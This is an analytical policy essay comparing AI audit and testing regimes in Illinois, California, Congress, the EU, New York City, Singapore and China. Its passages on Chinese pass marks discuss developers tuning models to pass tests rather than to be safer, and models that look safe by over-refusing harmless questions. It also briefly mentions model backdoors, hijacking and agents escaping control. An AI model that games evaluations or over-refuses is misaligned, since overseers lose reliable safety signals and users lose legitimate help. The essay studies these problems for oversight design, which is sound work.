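AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit needed to comply with state law must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. Each report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its access.

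An earlier version of the law banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bans them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's code, which is reasonable where that code is stricter. Complaints against accountants go to the accountancy board, which may know little about AI.

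SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, a state agency will set requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups on safety standards. The announcement doesn't mention the protection from lawsuits that the 2025 version offered to certified developers. Without that protection or a similar reward, developers have little reason to seek an assessment unless customers or another law require one.

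According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to license AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027. Illinois developers will therefore have to hire auditors a year before California's register must open, and possibly before any state has licensed an auditor.

### Congress and the attempts to override the states

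Developers dislike following several states' rules, and some politicians have tried to remove those rules without putting much in their place. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again promoting language that would stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The White House then issued an order meant to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

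OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three states' rules into federal law and then override the state laws (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). This would give developers one set of rules while keeping a version of the Illinois audit.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted similar legislation. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have had the director of CAISI license private verifiers (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)) and would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced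 the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on frontier developers.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of check. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois, but against frameworks that met federal minimum requirements. The largest would also retain a licensed verifier that could access unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

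The Illinois audit does not include that judgement of adequacy, which would be extremely hard to make. There is no agreed way to weigh faster software development against a small chance of a pandemic, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Developers would have a reason to prefer the more optimistic verifier. Under the bill, a new Commerce Department official would license the verifiers, and GAO would report each year on whether they remained independent of the industry.

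A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, it had no published threshold to meet and no such hearing.

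In exchange, states would give up the power to impose new duties on developers for frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal penalties, which would help if federal officials lost interest. But states could not set stronger requirements if the Commerce Department's minimum requirements were weak.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In case a federal law passes, Illinois will let developers comply with state law by following federal rules instead, if Illinois officials judge the federal audit and incident reports to be at least equivalent.

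### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many more companies and uses the EU's existing conformity assessment system for products. It sorts AI systems by use. Those it classes as high-risk, such as tools for hiring, marking exams, granting credit or assisting the police, must meet requirements for accuracy, security, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

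Most makers will assess their own systems. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, checks the product and its paperwork, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially changes the tool. No outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale, but national authorities can inspect it later and impose fines. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

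Notified bodies, which are private inspectors, mainly examine AI in products such as medical devices where existing product law already requires it, and some biometric systems, including certain uses of face recognition. A biometric company can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the European standards that give a product a presumption of legal compliance, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission.

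Those standards are late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, didn't reach public consultation until October 2025. Without standards or equivalent specifications, every biometric company that needs an assessment must go to a notified body, and those bodies have little agreed guidance on what to test. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that handle notified bodies' applications, which delayed firms that wanted to apply.

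The EU has responded by postponing the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay will spare companies from guessing what compliance means, but it also shows that a legislature can pass a testing law years before anyone is ready to carry out the tests.

A maker can also avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The Act as passed requires companies to document and register that conclusion, so a regulator that looks can find the companies that claimed the exemption.

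### The AI Office and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate their models, reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers directly.

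Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

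The Office can fine a developer for refusing access. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, roughly 300 times Illinois's maximum for a first violation. UK AISI had no such power when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test the model first. However, the Office doesn't approve models before release, so it may not evaluate a model until after millions of people have started using it.

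The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, rather than the Act itself, calls for developers to use outside evaluators. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission in 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories of its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own staff. They also agree to give some outside researchers free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbour that American testers have asked for.

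The Code lets a developer skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified tester, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The second exception is realistic, given how few people can do this work, but it may give developers a reason to set qualifications that nobody meets.

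Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Office by other means that its measures are adequate.

The Office spent its first years mostly on preparation. It oversaw the drafting of the Code, helped produce guidelines on which models the Act covers, and sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help, including tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. It has had enforcement powers for four months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use them against a company that resists. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

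### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, long enough ago for researchers to check what companies did. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

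The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 15/20, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to post a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although the employer might then face a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

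For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law, since some used no automated tools and others used tools that the law didn't cover.

Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules defined that narrowly. The tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose a company's software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The company can say that the recruiter weighs the score equally with experience and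 education, and conclude that it needs no audit. It doesn't have to disclose this conclusion, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that uses no software or one that is breaking the law.

Auditors interviewed in related research said some clients had paid for an audit but, on their lawyers' advice, had not posted it. Those employers presumably feared that the figures would help someone sue them. Cautious lawyers therefore had a reason to argue that the law didn't apply, and the fines for breaking it were only $500 to $1,500 per violation.

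City officials did little to find out who was right. The responsible department received only two complaints in two years, according to the state comptroller's December 2025 review. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations. When the department checked 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about the tools to the city's helpline, which failed to direct three-quarters of them to the right place.

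### Reach, paperwork and supply

Supporters of compulsory audits can point to Meta, which declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice but must still comply with the AI Act. A mandate also removes the cost advantage of skipping an audit, at least among the companies it covers. However, thresholds exempt some developers. Illinois would not require an audit of a developer with $400 million in revenue, even if its model were as dangerous as any other company's.

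The opposing worry is that companies will produce documents without changing their products. Experience in New York City and Gujarat supports this. Gujarat required audits for years before researchers changed the auditors' incentives. Neither case suggests that requiring audits makes them honest, though the requirement probably makes honest audits more valuable.

The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that even an honest assessor may lack a good test. A statute that specified a bad test could lock it in, much as a premature standard would. The Illinois approach avoids this by leaving the choice of tests to each company, but companies can then choose easy ones. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better, since officials could update minimum requirements by rule as methods improved.

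The number of companies a law covers mostly determines whether there are enough assessors to carry it out. Illinois may need only about ten audits a year, which a field of a few hundred people could manage if the audits were fairly light. Placing permanent verifiers inside the largest developers would require far more staff. Europe's high-risk rules could cover thousands of products, so Europe probably had to rely on self-assessment for most of them.

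Legislators almost anywhere could copy the Illinois law's modest disclosure requirement. From January 2027, every large frontier developer operating in Illinois must file a disclosure statement and renew it each year, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of those that have filed. New York City could similarly require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims to be exempt, explain why. Employers that now say nothing would have to explain their reasoning in writing or visibly break the law.

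## Singapore and China: a voluntary and a compulsory national system

In China, a company can't offer a chatbot to the public until it has assessed the chatbot's safety and regulators have run their own tests. Singapore has test methods, specialist testing firms and a scheme for accrediting them, but companies can choose whether to use them. Both countries have most of the parts of a national testing system, so comparing them shows what a government can achieve with and without compulsion.

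### Singapore's toolkit and pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's technology and media industries, released a testing framework called AI Verify in 2022. Companies could use it to check their own systems against 11 principles of good AI governance. IMDA then set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary that now has about 200 member organisations. The foundation released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models.

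In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation started to involve outside testers through their Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Germany and Taiwan.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to come from outside the company. The test had to cover the whole application, because linking a language model to a company's databases and procedures creates new ways for it to fail. IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how companies chose which risks to test and how testers measured them, and did not ask to see the results.

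Most companies wanted to know whether their application was accurate, met the rules of their industry and avoided harmful content. The maker of a tool for screening job candidates measured bias with impact ratios, which New York City requires but Singapore did not. Most tests used a few hundred cases, and many took the two teams a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

Finding suitable test data was the most common problem, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Public benchmarks were little help to a bank that wanted to know whether its chatbot correctly answered questions about the bank's policies. Testers therefore had to write new test cases, often with a language model's help, and have busy specialists check the expected answers. Most also used language models to mark the results, and found that people had to check the marking.

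The pilot also showed how easily testers can overestimate what a test establishes. To have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester would need about 92,000 independent prompts. In an article printed in the foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 would be enough, but that many prompts have only a 63% chance of producing the failure even once.

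### A hospital tests its report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that reads the reports from a patient's colonoscopy and tissue samples. It extracts the main findings and follows American medical guidelines to recommend when the patient should have the next examination. The hospital wanted eventually to use it widely without a person checking every summary, so if the application missed a polyp in the reports, the patient could come back years too late.

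The hospital already scored the summaries with a popular open-source tool, but it wasn't sure the scores matched what a doctor would say. A general scoring tool may give every statement equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps could score well even though that one mistake made the recommendation useless.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), SoftServe, the consulting company that tested the application, split the task into two parts. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports and correct answers prepared with medical specialists. SoftServe's scripts compared eight facts in each summary, such as the number and size of the polyps, with those answers, and then compared the recommendations. SoftServe also wrote the medical guidelines as code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

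Some recommendations were right even though a fact behind them was wrong. This can happen when a patient has two findings that each call for an early return visit, because missing one doesn't change the recommendation. The same mistake could matter a great deal for a patient with only one of them, and testing the final recommendation alone would not have revealed it. SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once, as the hospital's prompt did.

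The accuracy figures are confidential to the hospital and SoftServe. The only change on record is that the hospital altered its prompt so that the application gave facts in a fixed format that SoftServe's scripts could read. SoftServe also suggested improvements, such as showing the sentence that each fact came from and sending uncertain cases to a doctor. It isn't clear from the published account whether the hospital adopted them, though it may well have. The public learned a useful way of testing medical summaries, but not whether this application was accurate or became safer.

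The sample was also too small for what the hospital wanted to do. Even if the application had made no mistakes in 100 reports, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%. At that rate, a hospital that processed 5,000 patients a year could give 150 of them the wrong advice. The published account refers to validating 1,000 examples to predict real-world accuracy.

Tests like this take little time or money, though. The hospital and SoftServe spent around 30 hours on theirs. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes another pairing, in which the firm Resaro tested an assistant for money-laundering investigators using 400 case summaries and 300 questions. The two companies spent about 150 hours on the test, plus 290 Singapore dollars on computing and similar expenses. Even the lightest of the frontier audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost at least $300,000.

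### The sandbox and the accredited testers

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD. The sandbox doesn't grant regulatory approval. It had tested 30 applications by May 2026, The Edge Singapore reported. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* covers a legal search engine, a hiring agent and a chatbot for children.

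Some of these tests could influence what a company buys. According to the AI Verify Foundation, when the firm AIDX tested a misinformation detector built by ST Engineering, it also ran two commercial safety filters through the same evaluation to compare them. A filter maker that loses customers after such a comparison has a clear reason to improve.

IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write a voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). More than 60 companies commented on it. The draft covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and attacks through hostile prompts. In October 2026 IMDA added a second kit, for AI agents, in which it tells testers to look at what an agent did during a task as well as its final output. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports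 that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The pilot's participants had also asked for accredited testers, and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). On 14 October the foundation accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) explains that the foundation examines each firm's technical skill, operations and finances, and accredits it only for particular kinds of testing. This limit avoids the problem that led the British government to defer accreditation, which was that firms' services vary.

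Accreditation lasts a year and is free, so the AI Verify Foundation doesn't lose income when it rejects an applicant. That is an advantage over the website seals that Edelman studied. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that a test covers only an agreed list of risks at one point in time, and that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe.

But the foundation promotes the testing industry, accredits firms and may introduce them to customers, and these roles can conflict. All five firms had taken part in its pilot, and Resaro had publicly called for accreditation. A small country has few experienced testers, so this isn't evidence of favouritism, but the foundation would find it awkward to withdraw recognition from a firm it has worked with for two years. The published criteria also don't mention rechecking a sample of finished tests, which helped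 to make auditors honest in Gujarat.

Singapore could have more influence abroad than at home. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The proposal builds on the starter kit and the sandbox, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If other countries adopt the standard and write it into contracts or laws, companies unfamiliar with the sandbox may have to use its methods.

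### What a Chinese service must do before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and exempt those that use it only internally. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot.

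The developer assesses the service itself or hires an outside body to do so. The developer then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with material such as its test questions and the list of keywords it uses to filter content. Provincial officials review the file and test the model. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the national office, and the CAC adds the service to a public list once it approves. A company that builds on a model someone else has filed can usually use a lighter registration procedure.

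The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and the total passed 600 in November 2025. The CAC also acts against companies that ignore the rules. In 2025 it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of one campaign.

The Interim Measures contain little technical detail, which the government has supplied in supporting documents (Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). A cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements in February 2024 (AGORA has a translation), and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced them in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process, so a developer that ignored it would take a large risk.

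### The pass marks

Few AI testing schemes have pass marks as specific as those in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard lists 31 kinds of risk in a model's output and has the assessor use three banks of questions.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions that may draw out harmful content | Bank of 2,000, updated monthly; at least 1,000 used in the test | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
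| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500; at least 300 used | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500; at least 300 used | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The developer must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The developer can't take training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

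The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse anything remotely sensitive. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers to these. Testers elsewhere could use a similar limit to catch models that look safe because they refuse harmless medical or security questions.

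The 90% pass rate is less lenient than it sounds because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so failures in ordinary use should be much rarer. The bigger weakness is that the pass mark covers all 31 risks together. The question bank may contain as few as 50 questions on a risk such as the promotion of terrorism, which is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A model could fail every question on three such risks and pass with about 92%. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this.

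Developers including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, together with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Developers know the categories and pass marks in advance, and can write the questions for their own assessments. The official tests are less predictable. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials put batches of questions to models, many about political subjects and Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said it had failed the first time without a clear reason, asked its competitors for advice, and passed on its second attempt after a process that took months.

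### Content control, security and frontier risks

China's standard combines political censorship with protections that most countries would want. The first group of risks includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the "national image", but also terrorism and the promotion of violence. Other groups cover discrimination, stolen trade secrets, invasion of privacy and harm to people's health. Services for uses such as medicine and finance must also avoid seriously inaccurate answers. A single pass rate covers all these risks, so outsiders can't tell whether a model that improved from 88% to 93% became safer for users or censors more political content.

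For security, the standard requires developers to look for hidden backdoors in their models, check their software for vulnerabilities, watch for attempts to hijack the models, and separate the computers used for training from those that serve the public. The assessor mostly reads documents and records to confirm that the company does these things. The security requirements have no equivalent of the 90% pass mark, such as a maximum share of hijacking attempts that may succeed. In this respect, the standard resembles ISO/IEC 42001, which certifies a company's procedures.

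The standard's 31 risks don't include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or an AI agent escaping its operator's control. Chinese researchers do study these dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and other subjects, and concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines". But the standard doesn't require developers to run such tests before launching a service. State agencies may run their own tests in secret, as American agencies do.

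CAISI's assessments suggest that the gap matters. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's step-by-step attack-building tasks, yet its developer, Z.ai, offers chatbots to the Chinese public and so has to satisfy the CAC. A model can evidently pass China's tests without refusing to give this kind of help.

### How far each system reaches

China's system clearly changes what developers do. They collect questions, filter training data, retrain models and delay launches until officials are satisfied. The content rules may be one reason DeepSeek's models repeated more misleading Communist Party narratives in CAISI's tests than American models did, though Chinese training data may explain some of the difference. A government that can affect a model's political answers this way could presumably also make developers train models to refuse to help with weapons, if it tested for that and enforced the result.

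Compulsory testing also makes developers concentrate on passing. A company that needs a 95% refusal rate has a strong reason to train its model on questions like the ones it expects, and little reason to worry about risks that aren't on the list. Staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who edited the standard's English translation think it is unclear whether the stricter requirements can be enforced while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Developers must reassess a model after an important update, but they do this themselves.

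Singapore can point to fewer results than China. A company that joins the sandbox can choose the risks that matter most to its users, and it has no reason to prepare its AI application for the test, because passing isn't required for anything. It may therefore learn more from a bad result than a Chinese developer would. But careless companies can stay out, so those that volunteer are probably more careful than average, like the firms that choose Cyber Essentials.

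The sandbox also has little influence over frontier developers. Changi General Hospital used a version of Anthropic's Claude. The hospital could rewrite the model's instructions or add a check by a doctor, but it couldn't fix a fault in the model itself, and because the results were confidential, Anthropic had no public score to improve. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tests models and helped lead the International Network's joint tests, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

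South Korea's system falls between voluntary and compulsory. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places legal duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI but only asks them to try to get outside certification. It also directs public bodies to give priority to certified products when they buy.

### How to compare the harm

There is no good evidence on which system prevents more harm. Pass rates can't show this, because the two countries define harm differently. A fair comparison would have to leave out political content and look at harms that both governments recognise, such as fraud, leaked personal data and dangerous medical advice. It would also have to count incidents per million uses, since China has far more users.

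Singapore could measure the effect of its own scheme fairly easily. If more companies applied than the sandbox could take, IMDA could choose by lottery and follow both those admitted and those turned away for a year. For medical summarisers, it could compare how often a specialist had to correct the recommendation in each group. The companies would have to share their results, which the present rules allow them to keep secret.

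China has no obvious comparison group because its rules apply to every public service. An independent tester could still ask filed chatbots two sets of questions about the same dangers, one in the style of the official tests and one in ordinary users' words. If a chatbot gave acceptable answers to 95% of the first set but only 70% of the second, its developer would have taught it to pass the test without making it much safer for the public.
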